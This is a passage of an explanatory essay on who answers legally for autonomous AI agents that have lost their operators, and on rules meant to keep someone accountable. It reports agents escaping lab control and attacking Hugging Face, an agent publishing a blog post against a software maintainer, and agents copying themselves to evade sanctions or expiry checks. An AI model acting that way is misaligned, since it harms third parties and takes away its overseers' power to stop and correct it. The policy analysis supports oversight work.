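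If the deployer dies or dissolves, the provider still has its own duties, but nobody is left to supply the people to oversee the agent. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* points out that the Act also can't resolve a case in which the "deployer" is itself an agent with no legal standing, such as when one agent sets up another. A regulator could try to treat the person behind the first agent as the deployer of both, if there is such a person.

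None of this would help the reader much anyway. An ordinary newsletter isn't a high-risk system, and the Act works mainly through regulators and fines, with no general right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) is more useful. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim who can't reach the manufacturer may be able to claim against an importer or certain other businesses in the supply chain. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and that exemption could cover a downloaded model or the program that runs it. If no liable business exists or the liable one is insolvent, member states may choose to compensate victims through a special scheme.

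### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair business practices, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the state to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack.

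The case depends heavily on what OpenAI knew. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed, exploitable and poorly supervised environment. The complaint adds that OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replies in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

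No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the suit. The state is seeking court orders changing how OpenAI operates, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, so the orders and the return of profits matter much more.

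Even if California won completely, we would learn little about ownerless agents, because OpenAI can pay, it has the logs, and a judge can order it to change its testing. State attorneys general had already written to the company demanding that it keep all relevant records, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. When an agent's operator is missing, there is nobody to send such a letter to, except perhaps the agent's suppliers.

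### Bills that would make developers pay

If the operator can't be found, a victim would often turn next to the model's developer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, a draft law in the US Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would make a victim's claim easier, because the developer couldn't escape liability by showing that nobody had told the model to do what it did.

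On 4 December 2026 the Act was still a discussion draft. Three members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican, had released an outline on 19 November. One of them, Don Beyer, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that they are still seeking comments on the text, so the liability rule may change. Hashim and colleagues add that most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would take effect in mid-2028.

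Two earlier proposals also aim at developers. One is the AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, which would remove much of the doubt about whether an agent's advice counts as one. Victims could sue developers for defective design or failure to warn, among other grounds. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a deployer could ask to be dropped from the case if the developer is available, solvent and within the court's reach, unless the deployer is liable for its own conduct. Victims could therefore still pursue the deployer when the developer is missing, but with an ownerless agent the deployer is usually the one who is missing. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law first.

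The other proposal is a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would apply joint and several liability when a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, so the victim could collect the full damages from either. In the example above, if the vendor counted as a developer, it would owe the reader the full $100,000, including the operator's share, which it could not recover from the operator's empty estate.

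### A defendant who is dead, unknown or too far away

If the operator has died, the reader can usually claim against the estate, but only for a limited time. California's Code of Civil Procedure generally allows one year from a person's death to sue over that person's liabilities, including any that hadn't arisen by then. If a reader is poisoned because of the newsletter 18 months after the operator's death, a claim based on the operator's carelessness would be too late. Heirs might be liable for their own carelessness if they knew about the newsletter and kept paying for it, but probably not if they had never heard of it.

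If the operator is alive but unknown, a claimant in California can sue a "Doe", a placeholder for a defendant to be named later. California's suit against OpenAI includes 100 Doe defendants. The claimant could then ask the court to order the model vendor or hosting company to identify the account holder. Courts tend to want some evidence that a claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous publisher. A bigger problem is that the company may have only a false name or a wallet address. With only a wallet address, the claimant can collect no more than what can be seized from the wallet.

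The remaining candidates may be easy to find but only distantly connected to the harm. Suppose the operator downloaded a free model whose developer published the weights two years ago and has never heard of the newsletter. The operator wrote the instructions, chose the topic and decided that nobody would check the advice. The developer could argue that these choices caused the illness and that it couldn't have foreseen them. AB 316 leaves that argument open. The person who wrote the software that connects the model to an email account could make a similar argument.

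### What courts have decided about software nobody controls

Two American cases tested how far the law applies when people start software and then give up control of it. Both involve blockchain programs rather than AI agents.

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hide where cryptocurrency came from by mixing many people's funds. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued. The law let the government block "property" in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. But Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the power to change its main contracts. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that these contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them, control them or stop others from using them. The Treasury therefore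 had no power to block them, and it lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The court interpreted one sanctions law and didn't decide whether anyone would have to compensate people harmed by such a program. Its reasoning doesn't cover contracts that somebody can still change. The ruling also didn't protect the people who wrote the code from prosecution. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two other charges. Storm asked the judge to overturn the verdict.

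The ruling probably matters less for an agent than it first appears to. The newsletter runs on a hosting company's server, and the company can erase it. Money in its wallet is still property, even if nobody can get at the keys. The part of an agent most like Tornado Cash would be an unchangeable smart contract that pays its bills. A government might need a new law to stop such a contract, and the Fifth Circuit judges said updating the old one was a job for Congress.

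The second case began when the founders of a trading platform handed control of it to the Ooki DAO. A *DAO*, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members make decisions by voting with digital tokens. The Ooki DAO had no directors, office or registered address. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO in 2022 for offering trades illegally, and delivered the legal papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge accepted this delivery after the Commission had also served the two founders as token holders. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together for a common purpose, and could therefore be sued.

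Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment, ruled that the DAO was a "person" under commodity trading law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close. The decision is a weaker guide for later cases than one reached after both sides had argued. It also left open whether each token holder would have to pay the fine personally. The founders, whom the regulator could identify, had settled separately for $250,000.

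The Ooki ruling makes it harder for people who act together through software to avoid a lawsuit. If a DAO votes on what an agent does, a court could follow the same reasoning and treat the voters as an association. The association in Ooki consisted of token holders and didn't include the software, and the judge didn't hold that a program can be a defendant. If one person released an agent and nobody votes on what it does, there are no members to form an association. If a DAO's members stopped voting years ago, a court would have to decide whether there is still a group to sue.

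### Is someone always answerable?

AB 316's supporters hold that humans are responsible for the harm their tools do, however autonomous the tools become. Some philosophers disagree. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for what they could have predicted, and that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, so some of its actions are nobody's responsibility. He called this a "responsibility gap". Peter Königs and others doubt that such gaps are a serious problem.

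Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the gap into a theorem. They propose four conditions for sharing out responsibility for an outcome:

- Only those who helped to cause the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew at the time.
- At least one participant has a share that isn't trivial.
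- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only where people and agents influence one another in a loop. For example, the operator reads each issue of the newsletter and adjusts the instructions, which changes the next issue. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Call the lowest product in the loop Λ. They argue that no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest such loop has n participants, their shares then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), and this is less than 100% whenever

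Λ > 1 − 1/n

If an operator and two agents each score 0.9 on the first number and 0.8 on the second, Λ is 0.72, so each of the three can bear at most 28% of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 84%, which leaves at least 16% that belongs to nobody.

The proof assumes that each agent's behaviour is a blend of following people and following its own policy, that the loop settles into one stable state, and that a participant has some foresight of an outcome exactly when it has some effect on it. It also assumes that who influences whom stays fixed, which wouldn't hold for an agent that keeps copying itself. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. As they acknowledge, this tests whether the model is internally consistent, and nobody has yet measured these quantities in a real system.

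The theorem's limit on foresight can't be right in general. Suppose the loop determines whether any reader falls ill, so there are only two possible outcomes. Under the theorem, the operator can give each outcome a probability of at most 28%, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The mistake seems to come from a step in the appendix, where the limit includes the outcome's prior probability, a term the main argument leaves out. An operator who can't predict a single sentence of the newsletter may still be almost certain that unchecked medical advice will eventually hurt somebody.

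The second condition is also much stricter than the law, and it would create gaps in responsibility even without AI. Under it, two drivers who each faced a 1% chance of a collision could bear at most 2% of the responsibility between them. Courts ask instead whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the danger. A driver who should have foreseen it can owe the full cost, however unlikely the crash was.

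Satisfying all four conditions wouldn't necessarily help a victim either. The model lets agents bear shares of responsibility, so a complete allocation could assign most of it to software that can't pay. The theorem also doesn't apply if no person is part of the loop, as with many abandoned agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that the impossibility disappears if one asks only whether the group as a whole caused the outcome.

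Matthias's argument is more convincing about blame than about compensation. It may well be unfair to blame a developer for something that no careful person could have predicted, but the law can make people pay without blaming them, as product liability often does, and a legislature could extend that to agents. The remaining problems are mostly practical. After an escape, the company that lost control of the agent is usually known and able to pay. A hidden operator is fully liable but has to be found. An injured person is worst off if someone anonymous ran a free model on their own hardware, arranged for the bills to be paid, and died more than a year ago. The injured person would still have to pay their own hospital bill, even though a lawyer might be able to explain exactly who was at fault.

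## Which rules could keep an accountable party attached to every agent?

The sick reader has nobody to sue only because the newsletter lost its operator. Legislators could try to stop agents from losing their operators, find new owners for those that have, make an agent's own money available to its victims, or forbid people to build ownerless agents. These rules would restore different things an operator supplies: a standard of conduct, access to records, someone to receive an alarm, the power to stop the agent, and a party who answers for harm. Each rule would be hardest to apply to an agent that somebody releases anonymously, because that person has already decided not to comply.

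### A named person and an expiry date

The simplest rule would require a named person for every agent. In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist calls this person the "human-of-record". That person would publicly authorise a defined scope of action, such as which kinds of email the agent may send and to whom, and would remain answerable even if the agent went beyond it. They could disable the agent at any time, and the agent would have to stop or consult them in circumstances set out beforehand. Anyone affected could trace an action back to them. In principle this restores all five functions, but they all depend on one person and are lost when that person dies.

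Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person attached to every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. Before the decision took effect, a record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The reader's lawyer could use such a record to find out who decided that nobody would check the newsletter's medical advice. But they concede that a record only makes somebody answerable. Accountability also requires that the person's explanation can lead to consequences, and an operator who has died can't give an explanation or face consequences.

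An expiry date deals with an operator's death better, because the agent stops unless somebody renews its permission to run. Suppose the newsletter's permission lasts 90 days, and its operator is equally likely to die on any of them. The newsletter would run without an operator for 45 days on average, and never for more than 90. A shorter period would shorten that time but would also shut down more agents whose operators were ill or on holiday. An operator could defeat the rule by writing a program that renews the permission automatically. An agent that copies itself would also escape the rule if each copy started with a fresh 90 days, so copies would have to keep the original's expiry date.

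The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to give agents permissions that generally last for a set time or a single session and that the agent can't pass on. It also recommends that each agent have its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically, and that one central system issue and track these identities so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove agents it no longer needs. This would help when an employee sets up an agent to send customers a weekly offer and then changes jobs.

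The framework is weaker on identifying who is responsible for the agent. IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or "a supervising agent". If that supervisor answers to another agent, an investigator may have to follow several links before reaching a person. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, so the organisation can still be sued. Someone who releases an agent anonymously has no such organisation behind them and no reason to follow the framework. If the agent has its own wallet and server, an expired permission stops it only when a supplier enforces the expiry date.

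### Registration and customer checks

Suppliers could enforce an expiry date if they had somewhere to look it up. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments need to decide what the rules should be and also build the systems for making and applying them. One of her examples is a system for registering and identifying autonomous agents.

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a registry that would link each agent to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check the agent's actions against legal terms attached to its entry, and revoking the agent's authority would act as a "legal kill switch". The paper also calls for organisations to admit only registered agents. This would restore a standard of conduct and a party who answers for harm, and anyone with an alarm to report would know whom to tell. But in the paper's view, most organisations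 already have agents running without approval, and they can't register agents they don't know about.

Honest operators may need a reason to register. The voluntary blockchain registries attracted plenty of entries, but few of those entries listed a service. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes three tiers of registration, including a basic tier that gives an agent a unique identifier, making it visible to the legal system, and a standard tier that adds legal protections to attract volunteers. The proposal is modelled on company law, which limits how much a company's owners can lose but allows courts to set the limit aside and pursue the people behind the company. Limited liability is valuable to an operator who might be sued, but an operator whom nobody can find gains little from it, because anonymity already protects them from the whole claim.

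A law could instead put the duty on suppliers, by requiring model vendors and hosting companies to check who their customers are, as banks do, and forbidding them to serve unregistered agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar for companies that provide large models, which would ask each agent for valid credentials, look it up in a register of sanctioned agents, and keep records for auditors. Large models are expensive to train, so few companies provide them, and regulators know who those companies are.

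Payment companies could also limit what agents do with money. AI Frontiers describes proposals informed by an August 2026 workshop that Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, held for 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and elsewhere. One aim was to make it harder for a rogue agent to get large sums through the financial system.

Of the rules meant to keep an owner attached, customer checks are probably the most useful against anonymous release, because they don't need the releaser's cooperation. An agent without credentials would have to find a supplier that didn't ask for them, perhaps abroad. Its creator could also get around the checks by paying somebody to lend their name, or by running a downloaded model on their own hardware. Hosting checks may become less effective if models can copy themselves without access to a data centre. *Law at the Speed of AI*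 cites research on whether they can, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

A check made when an account opens also can't show whether the customer is still alive later. The newsletter's operator would have passed it. If the vendor had to confirm the operator's identity again every 90 days, it would learn of the death within that time and could stop the agent. Registration, expiry and customer checks therefore work much better together than separately. The register names the person, that person must confirm their identity again by the expiry date, and the vendor cuts off the agent if they don't.

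### What open-source projects have tried

Some people who deal with agents have written their own rules without waiting for legislation. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* compares the policies of six open-source software organisations and scores each from 0 to 5 on several subjects. A 4 means the rule is mandatory and explicitly covers autonomous agents, and a 5 means the organisation can also verify or enforce it.

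| Organisation | Responsibility | Enforcement | Does the policy address an agent with no human contributor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | 4 | 3 | Yes, it bans them |
| matplotlib | 4 | 5 | Yes, it bans them |
| OpenInfra | 3 | 2 | No |
| SymPy | 2 | 2 | No |
| Apache | 2 | 2 | No |
| Linux Foundation | 2 | 1 | No |

The agent MJ Rathbun tested two of these policies within days of each other in February 2026. The matplotlib project already had a rule against such contributions, but SymPy, a mathematics library, did not. SymPy had assumed in its policy that a human was using the AI and would take responsibility, and someone complained on its mailing list that with an agent "no human will be held accountable". Jassem Manita, one of the paper's two authors, proposed an amendment on 13 February, but SymPy had not adopted it by 7 May.

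The matplotlib policy has the strictest enforcement, because the project can ban offenders and report them to GitHub. But it applies only to what happens on the project's own pages. It kept the agent's code out but did not prevent the blog post attacking the maintainer.

LLVM, which makes tools for building software, requires a human contributor to read all AI-generated code before submitting it and to be able to answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI. This rule doesn't depend on knowing anyone's name. An agent with no human behind it can't honestly meet the requirement, but it could answer the questions itself, and a reviewer would struggle to tell that no human was involved.

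These policies restore a standard of conduct and the power to refuse an agent, but only within one project. The burden falls on the maintainers, who are often volunteers. That may be why the paper found that both the projects and the regulators neglect maintainers' workload more than any other subject.

### Giving the agent to whoever can control it

If prevention fails, the law could give the agent a new owner. Fagan draws on two old principles of property law. Under *accession*, something new belongs to whoever owns the thing it is most closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Under *first possession*, something unowned belongs to the first person to take control of it, as a wild animal usually belongs to whoever catches it.

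Accession works when the connection is obvious. Suppose an employee builds an agent on a company's private server and then leaves. The agent later creates a second agent there. Nobody knows where the second agent came from, but only the company can use the server, so Fagan would make the company the second agent's owner.

It is harder to decide who should own an agent that runs on rented cloud servers. Fagan decides against the cloud company, because it did nothing to attract the agent, doesn't control it, and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. He would instead give the agent to the first person who gets past its encryption and takes custody. Custody is easy to verify, since a person either has access to the code or doesn't. Someone who is good at breaking encryption may be bad at running newsletters, but they can sell the agent to someone who runs them better.

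Fagan also rejects automatic government ownership. A government with legal title to every untraceable agent would still have to capture each one, and its title would remove everyone else's reason to try. Under a first-possession rule, the government can compete with private captors.

A captor who took over the newsletter would rewrite its instructions, keep its logs, receive complaints, and be able to shut it down. They would also owe tax on its income and be liable for any harm it did from then on. It is much less clear who would pay the reader who is already ill. If captors inherited an agent's old debts, they would not capture the most harmful agents, but if they didn't, the reader would get nothing from the new owner.

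The rule has other drawbacks. Several people may spend money chasing the same agent when only one can capture it. Breaking into a cloud account is also illegal, and Fagan acknowledges that legislators and cloud companies would have to change their rules to permit it. If they did, a captor might break into an agent whose operator was alive but private. A public notice and a waiting period would reduce that risk. The law may similarly require a restaurant to hold a forgotten wallet for some time before keeping it.

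Some agents cost more to capture than they would be worth to the captor. Suppose it would cost $8,000 to break into the newsletter, which a captor could then sell for $3,000. Nobody would try without a reward of at least $5,000. Fagan proposes that governments or charities offer such a reward, called a *bounty*, to the first person to take custody of a harmful agent or eliminate it. By Fagan's test, a $5,000 bounty is worth offering if the benefit of stopping the newsletter exceeds the bounty plus the cost of running the scheme. If the government captures the agent first, it doesn't have to pay the bounty.

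A bounty could also encourage people to release harmful agents secretly and then collect the reward for catching them. Copying would make this worse, because a reward for each copy would give hunters a reason to let the agent multiply. Rewarding only the removal of the last copy would require proof that no others existed.

Even so, capture works better than any registration rule for agents released anonymously, because it requires nothing from the person who released them. Sekoia's $7 purchase showed that taking control can be cheap, and a first-possession rule would provide the legal authority Sekoia lacked. But the rule would help little with an agent that nobody can find or decrypt.

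### Making the agent's own money pay

Other proposals would let courts act against the agent itself. Leibo and colleagues take the idea from maritime law. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself. If the owner doesn't come to defend it, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or order the "arrest" of its software.

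Qu and colleagues describe a limited form of legal personality under which victims could sue an agent, and courts could fine it or order it to stop. The law could also require the agent to carry insurance or post a *bond*, which is money set aside in advance to pay claims. This legal status would be granted for practical reasons and would not give the agent rights like a human being's. Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in Roman law, under which slave owners could give a slave a separate fund for doing business and owed creditors no more than the fund contained.

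That cap also raises the main objection. Suppose the newsletter had posted a $10,000 bond and the reader's losses are $100,000. If the operator is dead and penniless, the reader is $10,000 better off than without the bond. But if the operator is alive and rich, and the law now treats the agent as the only defendant, the reader loses $90,000 that they could have recovered from the operator. Operators would then have a strong incentive to let their agents take the blame. Truthdig calls this "responsibility laundering". Pope Leo XIV made a similar objection on 30 October 2026, when he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026).

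Qu and colleagues also worry about a liability shield. They would let courts reach the agent's funds while keeping people liable if they materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. The reader could then take the $10,000 and still sue a living operator for the other $90,000. This answers the objection about compensation, but it doesn't fully answer the Pope's, since people might still come to think of the agent as the wrongdoer, whatever the statute said about who pays.

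If humans remain liable, it is unclear what legal personhood adds. A legislature could require a bond and let victims claim on it directly without making the agent a legal person. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, which argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Rajagopalan notes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Making an ownerless agent a legal person would not supply such an officeholder.

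A court could appoint a guardian to fill that role. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since a guardian can disappear as easily as an owner, and they argue that any rule requiring a human sponsor fails for the same reason. They conclude that agents without a sponsor will need a default legal status of their own. But Rajagopalan's examples suggest another answer: make somebody responsible for appointing a replacement. That would work for the newsletter if a court could find it and give the new guardian its passwords, but it would fail for an agent whose keys nobody holds.

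Sanctions also have to affect the agent. Leibo and colleagues report the argument that fines can deter an agent with property because it has something to lose. This assumes the agent cares about keeping its money, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that people cannot be sure what an agent is trying to achieve. An agent that wanted only to publish as many newsletters as possible might ignore a small fine but respond to fines that left it unable to pay for its server.

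An agent under sanctions might also copy itself and obtain new credentials, as a dishonest business closes and reopens under another name to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues suggest putting new agents from a sanctioned operator on probation and recording which agent created which. They would also make the right to trade depend on a registered title that a court could revoke. Other agents would then have to refuse to deal with the offender or risk sanctions themselves. Fagan doubts that legal personality can solve the problem of hidden ownership, because an agent that was a legal person could create untraceable agents and have them secretly send it their earnings, as a human tax evader might.

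Bonds and insurance work best when someone other than the agent holds the money, because a court may be unable to seize a wallet without the keys. Besides paying claims, an insurer would probably have a financial reason to set rules for the agent, demand records and respond to an alarm. It would also still be there after the operator died, provided the agent kept paying its premiums. But someone who releases an agent anonymously won't voluntarily post a bond or buy insurance. Vendors or hosting companies would have to refuse to serve agents without a bond, so this approach depends on the same suppliers as registration does.

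### Refusing to build such agents, or learning to live with them

Developers could also decide not to make agents that are so hard to control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then decides how to use a tool, then controls which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues find that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and they fear that an agent free to write any code could override human control. They favour semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

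This rule would miss some ownerless agents and cover many that have owners. The newsletter could run for years with a fixed set of tools for searching, writing and sending email, which would put it one level below the limit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far more capable of writing their own code, and they had an owner throughout. Coding agents with that ability are now ordinary products, so a strict ban would cover many systems whose operators can switch them off. A narrower law could forbid people from releasing an agent that nobody can stop.

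Either ban would depend on developers and operators obeying it. Qu and colleagues expect legal risk to discourage companies more than people who act out of ideology, curiosity or malice, particularly if releasing an agent is cheap. A ban would let authorities prosecute someone who released an agent, if they could identify that person, but it wouldn't give anyone control of the agent.

Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that self-sovereign agents are inevitable, and he compares them to a new species entering an ecosystem. He expects people to have to fight some of them and find a kind of symbiosis with others. He also considers it plausible that the world should want more models with downloadable weights, to give people the best possible means of defending themselves.

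That would make customer checks less effective. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many more attackers than defenders would benefit, which nobody has measured. Ball's claim of inevitability also matters less to the choice of rules than it might seem, because he thinks the number of these agents that turn to crime will depend partly on incentives that laws and institutions create. A rule that keeps that number small could be well worth having even if a few always get through.

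The table compares what each rule would restore if the people it applies to complied.

| Rule | What it restores | Who has to comply | If someone releases an agent anonymously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | All five functions, while that person is alive and willing | The operator | There is no name |
| Expiry date | The power to stop the agent | The operator, and a supplier that enforces the date | The agent stops only if a supplier enforces the date |
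| Registration | A standard of conduct, a contact for alarms, and a party who answers for harm | The operator | The agent is unregistered, which gives suppliers a reason to refuse it |
| Customer checks | The power to stop the agent, and some records | Model vendors, hosting companies and payment companies | The agent needs a supplier that doesn't check, a borrowed name or its own hardware |
| Open-source project policies | A standard of conduct and the power to refuse the agent, within one project | Contributors and maintainers | The project can refuse the agent but can't stop it elsewhere |
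| First possession and bounties | All five functions after capture, but perhaps not payment for earlier harm | The captor, once the law permits capture | The rule still works if somebody can find and decrypt the agent |
| Limited personality with a bond or insurance | Some money for victims, and perhaps an insurer that sets rules and receives alarms | Whoever sets up the agent, and the insurer | There is no bond unless suppliers demand one |
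| Ban on building or releasing such agents | Nothing for an agent that is already running | Developers and operators | The releaser has broken the law, but the agent keeps running |
| Stronger defences | None of the five, though possible victims can protect themselves | Possible victims | The defences work as well as they would against an agent with an owner |
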